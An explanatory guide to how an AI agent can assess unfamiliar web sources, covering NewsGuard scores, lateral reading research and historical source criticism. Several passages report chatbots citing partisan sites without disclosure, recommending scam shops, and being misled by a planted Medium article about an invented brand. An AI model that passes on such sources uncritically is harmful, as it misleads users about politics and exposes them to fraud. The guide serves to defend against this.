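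A label of "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" is less stable than the numeric score, because a small revision can push a site across the line at 60. When the team measured how often politicians linked to untrustworthy sites, the full scores gave steady results across versions of the database. With the two labels, the choice of version could distort the trend, for example by producing a spike in untrustworthy links from Republicans after 2020. An agent should keep the score and its date, and treat 58 and 62 as nearly the same.

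Raters sometimes change a score because they were wrong. NewsGuard had found that the website of the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, repeatedly published false content. A senior executive at the paper argued that a few dubious headlines had to be weighed against the number of stories it published. NewsGuard agreed, reversed the finding and wrote that it had "made a mistake", according to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism.

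NewsGuard covers some countries much better than others. Lühring's team checked sources in the US, Britain and Germany by hand and found that NewsGuard missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic, according to the Vienna institute where several of the team work (Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025)). But the team's slides show that about 76% of the rated sources are American. In a study of Twitter, *Friends as Sensors* (2026), the most shared domains without a rating included several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. On Bluesky, another social network, NewsGuard's scores covered only 16% of posts with links, according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025).

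Average scores also vary between countries, from 57 in the United States to 77 in Germany and Austria. An agent could use a country's average as a starting point for an unrated site, but it would mostly reflect how well the country's outlets follow NewsGuard's standards, which don't suit every country equally. Where journalists are in danger, an excellent outlet may hide its writers' names. Such a site gets 95 instead of 100, which NewsGuard acknowledges as a weakness of its system.

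### The charge of political bias

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who went on to chair the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of organising advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. The next month he added that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard replied that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. The company's standard example of an apolitical criterion is publishing corrections, which it says there is no liberal or conservative way to do.

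Right-leaning sites do score lower on NewsGuard on average. Lühring thinks NewsGuard is unlikely to be biased against them, either in choosing sites or in scoring them. She attributes the lower scores to the many small partisan sites on the American right that have no proper editorial practices and disclose little about themselves. The sites NewsGuard misses also don't lean systematically to one side.

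This evidence makes deliberate bias less likely, but it is indirect. The team notes in its slides that outsiders can't reproduce or validate NewsGuard's ratings. Even if analysts apply the criteria fairly, the scores could exaggerate a difference in accuracy. A one-person political site with no stated editor, writer's biography or record of corrections would lose 22.5 points even if everything it published were true. A more direct test would have fact-checkers judge random articles from left-leaning and right-leaning sites without seeing who published them.

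Other critics think raters pay too little attention to politics. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that both ordinary users and experts often consider an outlet's political alignment when they judge its reliability. The paper suggests that NewsGuard leaves alignment out because it has a commercial interest in appearing neutral, and warns that ignoring alignment could help propagandists. For an agent, alignment matters most when the claim itself is political, and much less when the claim is a routine fact such as a bus time.

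The dispute with the US government continues. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's internal records, and the company handed over more than 41,000 pages. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, arguing that the FTC was unconstitutionally punishing it for its journalism. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation. It dropped the demand in April, after a settlement with three large advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from steering an advertiser's money according to judgments about an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC had already imposed a similar condition when it approved a merger between two other large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic.

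NewsGuard wants the courts to stop the FTC from enforcing the merger condition. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The appeal judges asked him what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. The case is about what the government may do to a rating company, so the decision is unlikely to settle whether the ratings are fair.

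### Scoring a three-month-old site

Suppose two former reporters start a site about their town's council, and an agent finds it three months later. NewsGuard hasn't rated the site, so the agent applies NewsGuard's published criteria itself and gives it 65.5 points. The site names its owners (7.5 points), labels its few advertisements (7.5), gives an editor's name and address (5) and has short biographies of its writers (5). It keeps opinion separate from news (12.5), its headlines match its stories (10), and the stories cite council minutes and named people (18).

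The two remaining criteria, on false content and corrections, carry 34.5 points and seem to require a track record. If the agent withholds those points because the site has none, the total is 65.5, which still passes the threshold of 60.

NewsGuard's own rules are more generous. A site less than a year old can pass the corrections criterion if the analysts find no clearly false claims that needed correcting. It can also pass the first criterion if they haven't found seriously misleading content on it. The council site could therefore score 100, the same as a newspaper that has corrected its mistakes for decades. The lower total and this one are based on the same three months of articles, and they differ only in how the scorer treats missing evidence. An agent should therefore give either score little weight.

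The lower total is also fragile, because a single undisclosed advertising deal would cut it by 7.5 points and the site would fail with 58. If its writers used pseudonyms instead, the site would still pass with 60.5.

A dishonest publisher could imitate much of this site in an afternoon. A language model can invent an owner, an editor and some biographies, write sober headlines, and label a page "opinion". Those features and advertising labels are together worth 47.5 points. NewsGuard's analysts have some protection because they investigate ownership and contact publishers, but an agent that reads only the site has none. Whether the site passes would then depend on the 18 points for responsible reporting, so the agent should focus on those by opening the council minutes and checking that they match the stories.

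### What a missing rating shows

NewsGuard uses web traffic to choose most of the news sites it rates, so a missing rating mainly suggests that a site is small, new or in a country the company doesn't cover well. Microsoft, which includes the ratings in a search tool for students, tells users that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad and may just have a smaller audience than most news sites.

A missing rating, like a missing reputation, means more for a site that claims to be large. A page that calls itself one of Germany's most-read news sites but has no NewsGuard rating is suspicious, because NewsGuard misses few large German sites. If a site makes the same claim about Kenya, a missing rating isn't a reason to suspect it.

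An agent also has to know what kind of list it searched. If the list contains only unreliable sites, a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site is reliable. As a made-up example, suppose a blacklist contains 20% of unreliable sites and no reliable ones. All reliable sites and 80% of unreliable ones are then missing from it, so a reliable site is 1.25 times as likely to be missing as an unreliable one. An agent that initially gave a site a two-thirds chance of being reliable should raise that to about 71%.

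An agent should record "not listed" separately from any score, as the Admiralty code does with unknown sources, because it's easy to read far too much into a missing rating. To compare the Iffy index with other ratings, Lin and colleagues had to give the top score of 1 to every site that wasn't on it. That included whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers scored 0.00 and Media Bias/Fact Check scored 0.11.

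Users may soon have to interpret missing ratings too. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, adds the scores beside the sources a chatbot cites. TASS, the Russian state news agency, has a score of 15 out of 100. The extension labels sources the chatbot has already used, so it can warn the reader but doesn't help the model choose better ones. It covers about 13,000 sites, so many good specialist pages will have no score.

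A month later NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot of its own that answers only from 12,000 news and information sources it has rated as generally reliable. These go beyond big newspapers to include local news startups and the websites of hospitals and local governments. But the chatbot excludes unrated sources as well as those that failed, so it would miss a contaminated well that only an unrated community page had reported.

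## Finding out who is behind a source

When a site has no rating, an agent can do part of a rater's job by finding out who publishes the site and what that publisher wants. Professional fact-checkers usually leave a site within a minute rather than start by reading it carefully.

### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year students at Stanford. All of them could click on anything, open new tabs and search the web.

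In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of pediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools not to treat any group of pupils as particularly at risk. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians wouldn't commit to either, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College.

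The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Historians who left took 88 seconds and students who left took 100. Two historians and nine students never left. Many of those who trusted the page cited its official-looking logo, its .org address, the doctor's name or the scientific abstract. Seven historians commented on the list of references. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the page, then searched for the College's name and read its Wikipedia entry. When he returned to the article, he saw that the advice against singling out any group was partly about gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

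Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its publisher before reading it closely. It worked even better on minimumwage.com, a site that argued against raising American wages. The site said it belonged to the Employment Policies Institute, which called itself a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians and ten students also discovered it, but they took six to seven minutes on average, and the researchers gave a hint to anyone who hadn't found the institute after five minutes.

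Leaving early helped because the publishers controlled everything on their own pages, and the facts that mattered were elsewhere. Speed alone was no advantage. In a third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a Californian lawsuit about teachers' job security. The students were fastest, at 1 minute 42 seconds, and the fact-checkers slowest, at 2 minutes 8 seconds. But the fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for how well they verified the answer, against 2.4 for historians and 2.3 for students. They had spent the extra time reading the list of search results before opening any of them.

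Two historians left both sites' opening pages within about half a minute, as the fact-checkers did, and quickly recognised the College's position. This suggests the method matters more than the profession, though two people are weak evidence. Participants also did well in the study mainly by identifying publishers, on sites where the publisher's identity mattered a great deal. Nobody tested whether they could tell if higher wages make Danish food more expensive. Lateral reading can show who is making a claim and why, but the claim may still be true.

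### Teaching the method

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested lateral reading at an American public university. Four instructors taught the method to 136 students and gave 94 others their usual civics course. Afterwards, the students taught lateral reading were more likely to leave a web page to check it elsewhere, and more likely to judge it correctly. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

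*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined the results of 64 controlled studies, which had 17,120 participants in total. Lateral reading training improved scores by 0.55 standard deviations, so an average trained person would score higher than about 71% of untrained people. Three older approaches, which rely more on close reading and comparing documents, improved scores by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, but the margins of error overlap. A new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small loss to a very large gain.

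Across all four approaches, training improved people's searching by 0.51 standard deviations but their credibility judgments by only 0.29. People apparently learn to look things up more easily than they learn to weigh what they find. An agent could develop the same weakness if its developers reward it for searching but don't check its conclusions.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults, found small gains from training, some too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups did no better than the control group, which had also improved. Forgetting is less of a problem for an agent, because its developers can include the instructions in every task.

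### Steps for an agent

An agent should start with the publisher's name, which is usually in the site's footer, legal notice or "about" page. One fact-checker looked at minimumwage.com for six seconds before opening its "about" page to find the name of the institute behind it. She then read the institute's description of itself, called it "profoundly not helpful" and searched elsewhere.

The wording of that search affects whether the results come from the publisher or from others. One historian typed "minimum wage.com" without quotation marks and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. An agent can avoid this by putting the exact name in quotation marks, excluding the publisher's web address from the results, and adding a word such as "owner" or "funding". It should also read through the list of results before opening any of them, because publishers work hard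 to get their own pages to the top.

Next, the agent should trace the source's ownership and funding until it reaches a person or organisation whose interests it can identify. If the fact-checkers had stopped at the institute, they would have reported that a nonprofit research group ran the site. Company registers and charity accounts can help, although some registers accept whatever a company enters.

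An agent checking a named author needs a page that the publisher doesn't control, such as a professional register, an employer's staff list or earlier articles elsewhere. A fake clinic can name a real doctor, so the agent should also look for a page where the doctor or their employer mentions the clinic.

If the site claims to be a known outlet or shop, the agent should get the genuine address from somewhere else and compare the two character by character, preferably with code. A familiar name inside a longer address doesn't show that the brand owns the site, because anyone can register a brand's name with "-outlet" added.

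The fact-checkers visited six sites on average before they reached a conclusion about minimumwage.com. An agent could use that as a rough guide, but should stop earlier if nothing else it could find would change what it does. For a museum's opening hours, it only has to confirm that the site belongs to the museum. If the user is about to send the site £800, the agent should keep searching until it has identified the seller, or tell the user that it couldn't.

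### Partisan sites that look like local news

Chatbots often don't say who owns a source, even when that is easy to find out. In a test published in Politico on 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan sites that look like local news outlets, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

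ChatGPT cited such a site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2% each, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so most of the differences between adjacent chatbots in this ranking are only one or two answers and could be chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period.

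Checking who was behind two Alaskan news sites would have taken little work. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on 30 May 2026. On 7 August the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local outlet, reported that an organisation called American Independent Media was behind it, and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. A search for either site's name could have found that report seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit.

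NewsGuard sells source labels, so it benefits from alarming results. Its questions also involved sites it had already chosen, and ordinary election questions may bring up partisan sites less often. The audit measured whether chatbots disclosed a site's politics, not whether they repeated anything false. A site funded by a party's allies can report the date of a debate correctly, but someone reading its account of a candidate needs to know who funds the site.

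In 2024 NewsGuard described 167 sites that posed as local news outlets and regularly spread false stories serving Russian interests. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created them. An agent can check whether an outlet is local by looking for evidence from the town itself, such as council minutes that mention the outlet's reporters.

### Shops that are not what they claim

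*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test that The Verge first reported. Podqi, a brand-protection company, asked three chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites included shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses.

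*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026. About 9% mentioned a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away, so roughly one in twenty of all answers recommended a risky site.

The chatbots gave risky addresses most often when asked about international delivery and regional sites, in 16% of answers. Sometimes they invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. An agent can avoid this error by using the list of regional shops on the brand's main site.

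Abandoned addresses are harder to deal with because a fraudster may later take them over. An agent should therefore check an address each time it recommends it. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found cloned shops in ChatGPT's results, including copies of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm.

Podqi prepared its questions in advance, so the test doesn't show how many shoppers lost money. The company also sells protection against the problem it measured. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, so the average may already be out of date. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft counted only links controlled by attackers and found them in 1.7% of 2,905 AI answers to questions such as how to log in to a brand's website.

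### How hard each clue is to fake

Logos, reference lists and .org addresses misled the historians because a dishonest publisher can add them as easily as an honest one. An agent should judge each clue by how much harder it is for a dishonest publisher to produce than for an honest one. A £5,000 website doesn't help to tell them apart, because it costs both the same. A medical registration is more useful because a practising doctor already has one, while an impostor would have to steal somebody's identity.

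| Clue | Honest publisher | Dishonest publisher | Value to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site design | Cheap | Equally cheap | Almost none |
| "About" page | Free | Free | Supplies names to search for |
| Named staff | Easy, unless publicity puts them in danger | Easy to invent, harder to give a past on other sites | Low until an outside page confirms them |
| Physical address | Easy for an office, awkward for someone working at home | Can rent a mailbox or copy an address | Low until an outside record connects it to the publisher |
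| Domain age | Takes years | Can buy an old address | Some use against quick frauds |
| Links from established bodies | Slow for a newcomer | Hard without deceiving or paying someone | High if the body knows the publisher |
| Signed provenance data | Easy with the right tools, which many lack | Can't sign as someone else without their secret key | High for a file's origin, none for its truth |

The effect of a clue depends on how common it is among honest sources and among fraudulent ones. Suppose 90% of honest shops and 85% of fraudulent ones have a polished design. A polished design then multiplies the odds that a shop is honest by only 1.06. If 30% of genuine clinics and 1% of fake ones have a link from a health authority, finding that link multiplies the odds that a clinic is genuine by 30, while not finding it only multiplies them by about 0.7. Clues that are hard to fake often raise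 the odds much more when present than they lower them when absent, because many honest publishers lack them too.

An old domain does not show that a source is credible. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collects 2,672 domains, nearly all with known credibility problems, and the median age among those with a registration date was 14 years. The median is high partly because one of the collection's two source lists dates from 2016 and can't include newer sites. Phishing sites tend to be new, so a recent registration is more worrying for a bank or shop than for a blog. An old domain may also have changed owners, which an agent can investigate through archived copies of the site.

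Signed provenance data is a record attached to a photo, video or document that shows who signed it and can reveal later changes. The signature lets an agent confirm that a photo came from a particular news agency. It doesn't show that the caption is true, and a propagandist can legitimately sign their own files.

The agent should apply the same test to the outside pages it finds, because a dishonest person can plant those too. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, describes a false article about an invented brand, posted on Medium, where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the article over the brand's own website. A post like that takes minutes to produce, so the agent should give it far less weight than an entry in a regulator's register.

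### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds nothing, the agent may just have searched badly. It should try former names, other spellings and the publisher's own language. It should also search for the authors, the phone number and a distinctive sentence from the page, which can show that the text came from somewhere else. The three-month-old council site may have no coverage yet, but its founders' names should appear on years of articles in their old newspaper. The walking club may be on the council's list of local groups.

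If these searches also find nothing, that means little for a village club but more for a business that should have left traces. In *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, the journalist Caswell (2026) describes falling for a fake shop and treats it as a warning sign when a shop claims years of trading but has almost no trace outside its own site. The agent should trust such a shop less. It should also avoid sending the user's money or personal details to anyone it can't identify, including a club.

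The agent also shouldn't supply missing details about who is behind a source from memory, or treat another chatbot's recommendation as proof that a business exists. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

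Searching can also leave a reader worse informed. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged news articles. Those who searched online to evaluate a false article were more likely to believe it than those who didn't search. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. Searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality sites, so it didn't simply make people better or worse at telling true articles from false ones.

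Aslett and colleagues attribute the problem to data voids, search topics with so little reliable material that a few poor pages fill the results. A new false story often creates a data void because the sites repeating it publish before anyone has checked it. People who searched for the false article's headline or URL were especially likely to find unreliable pages, since the copies used the same words.

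An agent that checks a source by searching could quickly mistake copies of a story for independent support. It should search for the publisher's name and describe the event in neutral words, because searching for the headline mostly returns copies of the same story. It should also judge the results before counting them as support. Ten unknown sites with the same story may have a single origin, so if the agent finds nothing else, its confidence in the story should barely change.

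Searching doesn't always backfire. The German trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, taught one group a strategy for checking claims online and found no evidence that it increased belief in false ones. On average, the strategy raised trust in trustworthy sources, while lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy ones. The two trials used different people, articles and instructions, so we can't tell which difference explains their results. Developers could test how searching affects their own agent more directly by recording its confidence in true and false stories before and after it searches.

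## Reading the document as a historian would

If the search for a publisher finds nothing, the agent has only the page itself. Historians are often in the same position, because many past events left a single surviving account. They use a method called source criticism, which establishes what a document is and then what it can prove.

Two handbooks, first published in 1889 and 1898, set out the method. Bernheim (1903), in *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, defines external criticism as deciding whether a source is admissible as historical evidence. Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, describe internal criticism, the next step, as determining what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether that belief was justified. They compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from the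 laboratory boy's report. An agent that knows about a flooded bridge only from a document is in much the same position.

### Establishing what the document is

External criticism covers who wrote a document, when and where, and whether anyone has changed it since. Many pages carry a name and a date, but Langlois and Seignobos treat even the most precise attribution as a presumption that needs checking. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered the mathematician Michel Chasles letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were genuine.

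Forgers often give themselves away with something that didn't exist at the supposed date. Rigsarkivet's *Kildekritik* (2024), a factsheet from the Danish National Archives, gives the example of a nineteenth-century letter that mentions mobile phones. The same kind of clue can date an undated page. The author wrote it after the latest event it describes, and probably before the next event they would have mentioned. A guide to a city's bus fares that includes the 2023 increase but omits the 2024 one probably dates from between the two.

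Medieval copyists sometimes slipped their own words into a text, and some writers continued other people's chronicles without marking where their own work began. Langlois and Seignobos look for these additions by checking for changes of style, contradictions and gaps in the argument. The same check can reveal that somebody has inserted a paragraph about online casinos into an old web guide to pruning roses.

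The named author may also have copied the content. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, borrowed passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, so those passages are not evidence about the ninth century. Likewise, a 2026 page that repeats a 2019 list of visa fees is evidence only of the 2019 fees.

Suspicion can go too far. Père Hardouin, a French scholar, attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and Langlois and Seignobos find him as ridiculous as Chasles. Small sites leave out names and dates for ordinary reasons, so an agent shouldn't treat a missing date as a sign of forgery. It also shouldn't believe a page just because the page is authentic. Authenticity only concerns where a document came from, and a company's real website can carry false claims.

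### Remnants and reports

Historians in Sweden, Denmark and Norway have routinely treated source criticism as a necessary foundation of their profession, according to *Changing the Subject*. Danish and Swedish teaching particularly emphasizes the difference between a remnant and a report. A document is a remnant when a reader treats it as a trace of the activity that produced it, and a report when the reader relies on what its author says about something else.

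Rigsarkivet's *Kildekritik* (2015), an earlier guide, uses the example of a Danish soldier's diary from the war of 1864. The diary is a remnant for someone studying how soldiers spelled or what paper they used, but a report for someone who wants to know what happened when the enemy stormed Dybbøl. It can therefore be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. Even a forged letter is a remnant, because it is evidence about the forger.

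Suppose an unknown firm claims in a press release that its battery will last 40 years. The release is good evidence that the firm made the claim, but poor evidence that the claim is true. An agent can nearly always write "the firm claims" and be correct. But this does little to help a buyer who wants to know whether the battery lasts, and repeating the claim may make it more believable.

Remnants can mislead too. Bagge (2016), in *Weibullskolen*, cites the rule that historians may not infer that an order was obeyed just because it was given. Similarly, a privacy policy is good evidence of what a company promised but weak evidence of what its staff do with the data.

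### Deciding whether to believe a report

Langlois and Seignobos argue that a document consists of many separate statements, any of which may be false while the others are accurate. They therefore object to readers' tendency to sort sources into good and bad ones and then believe everything in the good ones. In a record of a sale, they would judge the date, the seller, the buyer and the price one by one.

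A sincere tone is no help, because a practised liar can sound more convinced than an honest witness who is unsure. Precise detail isn't much better, because an author can describe a real event but change the person or town.

Before judging a statement, the agent has to work out what it means. "Laboratory tested" means only that somebody ran a test, whatever the result. The agent then has to ask whether the author could have known. A general who describes his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him, and figures for the dead are often guesses. Langlois and Seignobos also complain about reporters who wrote up meetings they hadn't attended. A café owner knows the café's opening hours but can't know whether it serves the best coffee in Wales.

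*Källkritik*, a set of Swedish lecture slides by Larsson, includes nearness and tendency, or bias, among the standard criteria for judging a source. Nearness favours accounts written soon after the event. Memoirs deserve special distrust because memoirists often wrote years later and confused one recollection with another. But someone who posts while running from a fire is badly placed to learn what caused it, despite being close to the event.

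The nearness rule also depends on having the right date. The historian Erik Lönnroth almost ignored a chronicle of the Swedish uprising of 1434 because he accepted that it dated from the 1450s. According to Bagge, historians now think its author wrote immediately after the events.

An author's reasons to mislead include money, vanity, loyalty to a group and the wish to please readers. Langlois and Seignobos advise asking what the author might have thought worth lying for, since this can differ from what the reader would lie for. A motive to lie should lower the agent's confidence in the statements it affects, but the rest of the document may be sound.

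Two Swedish brothers, Lauritz and Curt Weibull, applied source criticism very strictly in the early twentieth century. In 1911 Lauritz showed how Norse saga writers had gradually moved the sea battle of Svolder from the Øresund to the southern Baltic coast. The writers had reworked earlier accounts without new witnesses, so the details they added were worthless as evidence.

Bagge admires this work but thinks the brothers' strictness also led them to reject good evidence. One example concerns the Stockholm Bloodbath of November 1520, a mass execution soon after Christian II of Denmark conquered Sweden. The Weibulls held that Swedish churchmen had condemned the victims and that the king merely carried out the sentence. In 1523 three of the churchmen, who had put their seals to the accusation, wrote that they hadn't known it would lead to executions. The Weibulls dismissed this document as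 a worthless excuse.

Bagge doesn't believe the excuse either. But the document also describes the king passing judgment, and his part in the trial must have been common knowledge. If the three men had invented it, readers would have had less reason to believe anything else they wrote. An agent that discards every biased source will lose statements like this one. Discarding them may not make the agent more neutral, since Bagge argues that the Weibulls' dislike of nationalism shaped their conclusions.

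A statement that harms its author's purpose is more likely to be honest, but Langlois and Seignobos limit this rule to cases where the historian knows what effect the author wanted. Charles IX of France was boasting when he falsely claimed to have organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants, though the claim looks like a confession. An Athenian who criticises Athenians may be attacking a rival party. An agent often doesn't know what effect the author of an unfamiliar site wanted. For example, a shop that apologises for selling out may be advertising its popularity.

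### Historians and students with the same documents

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, compared how eight historians and eight American high-school students read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolutionary War. The documents included eyewitness accounts, newspaper articles, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel. Everyone thought aloud while reading and ranked the documents by trustworthiness. The students had average grades of 3.5 out of 4, and two of them answered more factual questions about the period than one of the historians.

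In *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites*, Baron (2012) summarises the three habits Wineburg identified in historians. Sourcing means looking at who produced a document before reading it, which the historians in his study did 98% of the time and the students 31%. Corroboration means comparing documents with each other. Contextualisation means placing a document in its time and place. For example, one historian read a letter that a colonial leader had sent to London and saw that its phrase about "sister colonies" was also an appeal for the colonies to stay united.

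The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel. The textbook described the colonists standing their ground, which contradicted the original accounts from both sides. A student with perfect grades ranked it first and thought it was "just reporting the facts".

The historians also took care to remember where a detail came from. One read that the colonists had lined up in "regular order" and remembered an earlier description of their formation. He looked back, found that it came from the novel, and dropped it. One student distrusted the novel at first but had absorbed parts of it by the last document. An agent that has read twenty pages in one conversation could easily make the same mistake, so it should store each claim with its source.

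The study had only 16 participants, and it describes how people read more than how often they were right. The historians could also read too much into a word. One decided that Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, looked down on ordinary people because his diary called the colonists "peasants". Wineburg points out that the word could be an insult but could also simply mean people who worked the land. An agent that looks for hidden motives in a page's wording risks the same error. The historians had some protection because they kept doubting their own interpretations, whereas Wineburg found that the students formed theirs quickly and rarely reconsidered them.

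### One page, sentence by sentence

Suppose a user who owns a Fennick F1, a fictional kitchen water filter, asks an agent whether it is still safe and whether the newer F2 would remove lead. The agent finds one relevant page, a press release dated 9 March 2026.

The agent starts with external criticism. The web address on the user's box leads to the same site, so the page very probably comes from the firm that sold the filter. The release has no named author, but the firm is responsible for it. The text doesn't appear anywhere else, so the firm probably wrote it. An archived copy from 10 March mentions four customers and the page now mentions eleven, so somebody has changed the text without updating the date.

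The agent then takes the sentences one at a time.

| Sentence | Could the firm know? | Reason to mislead | What the agent can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Today we launch the F2 cartridge." | Yes | Little | The F2 exists and the firm is offering it |
| "It removes 99.9% of lead." | Only from tests | Strong | What the firm claims |
| "An independent laboratory confirmed this in January." | Yes | Strong, and the firm doesn't name the laboratory | A reason to ask for the test report |
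| "One in three homes in the county has lead pipes." | Only from someone else's survey | Some, because worry sells filters | A reason to look for the survey |
| "The F2 fits the same housing as the F1." | Yes, it makes both | Little, because customers would return a cartridge that didn't fit | Advice on compatibility |
| "We withdrew the F1 after eleven customers reported cracked casings." | Yes | Some, to keep the number low | The F1 has a reported fault |
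| "No one was harmed." | Only if customers reported injuries | Strong | What the firm claims |
| "F1 owners can claim a full refund until 30 June." | Yes, it is the firm's own offer | Little | The offer exists, though the firm may not honour it |

The sentence about cracked casings may put off buyers, which goes against the firm's interest. But it also gives F1 owners a reason to buy the F2, and it could distract them from a worse fault. The agent can still accept that the firm received complaints, since the firm has little to gain by inventing them. The agent should treat eleven as a minimum, especially as the number has already risen.

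The firm benefits if people believe that "no one was harmed," even though the claim reads like part of the same confession, so the agent shouldn't use it to reassure the user.

The agent can now tell the user that the firm withdrew the F1 after reports of cracked casings and is offering refunds until 30 June. It can't answer the part of the question about lead, because it has found only the seller's word. If it had given the whole page one credibility score, the refund would have seemed too doubtful or the lead claim too reliable.

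Langlois and Seignobos expected a historian to ask these questions more than a hundred times on every page, until doing so became a habit. An agent can save effort by asking them only about the sentences it plans to use.

### Where the method fits the web badly

A manuscript in a library stays largely as it is, whereas a publisher can rewrite a web page without leaving any sign of the change. Fennick's page is evidence of what the firm was publishing when the agent fetched the page, and only the archived copy shows what it published in March. An agent should record when it fetched a page and keep a copy of the passage it relied on. Some sites also send different text to different visitors, so the user may open the link and not find the sentence the agent quoted.

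Correct style is now little evidence that a document is genuine. Langlois and Seignobos found that most forgers gave themselves away because they didn't know how people wrote at the time, but a language model can write a convincing legal notice, or a village newsletter from 1987, in seconds. Mistakes can still help when they point to a particular origin, such as another town's name in a supposedly local story.

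Incidental details are also less dependable when a language model may have written the page. Historians describe the institutions of the Gauls largely from Caesar's account alone, and Langlois and Seignobos see little danger in accepting such basic facts from a single document, reasoning that even a liar has to surround the lie with true details and has no motive to falsify them. But a language model can generate a false street name, founding date and caretaker with no motive and almost no effort. An agent shouldn't accept a detail on such a page just because a person would have had no reason to make it up.

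A page generated by a model may have no author who was in a position to know about what it reports. The agent can still ask where the model got its information. If the page summarises a council meeting, the agent should look for the minutes and read those instead. If the page cites no source and the agent can't find one, the page is evidence of little more than that somebody published it.

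## Estimating a new site's reliability from its articles, links and registration data

An agent may find twenty unfamiliar sites in one search, and reading each one sentence by sentence takes effort. Researchers have built programs that score whole sites automatically, using their names, links from other sites, text or registration records. A site that opened last month provides little of this data.

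### Asking a model about the name

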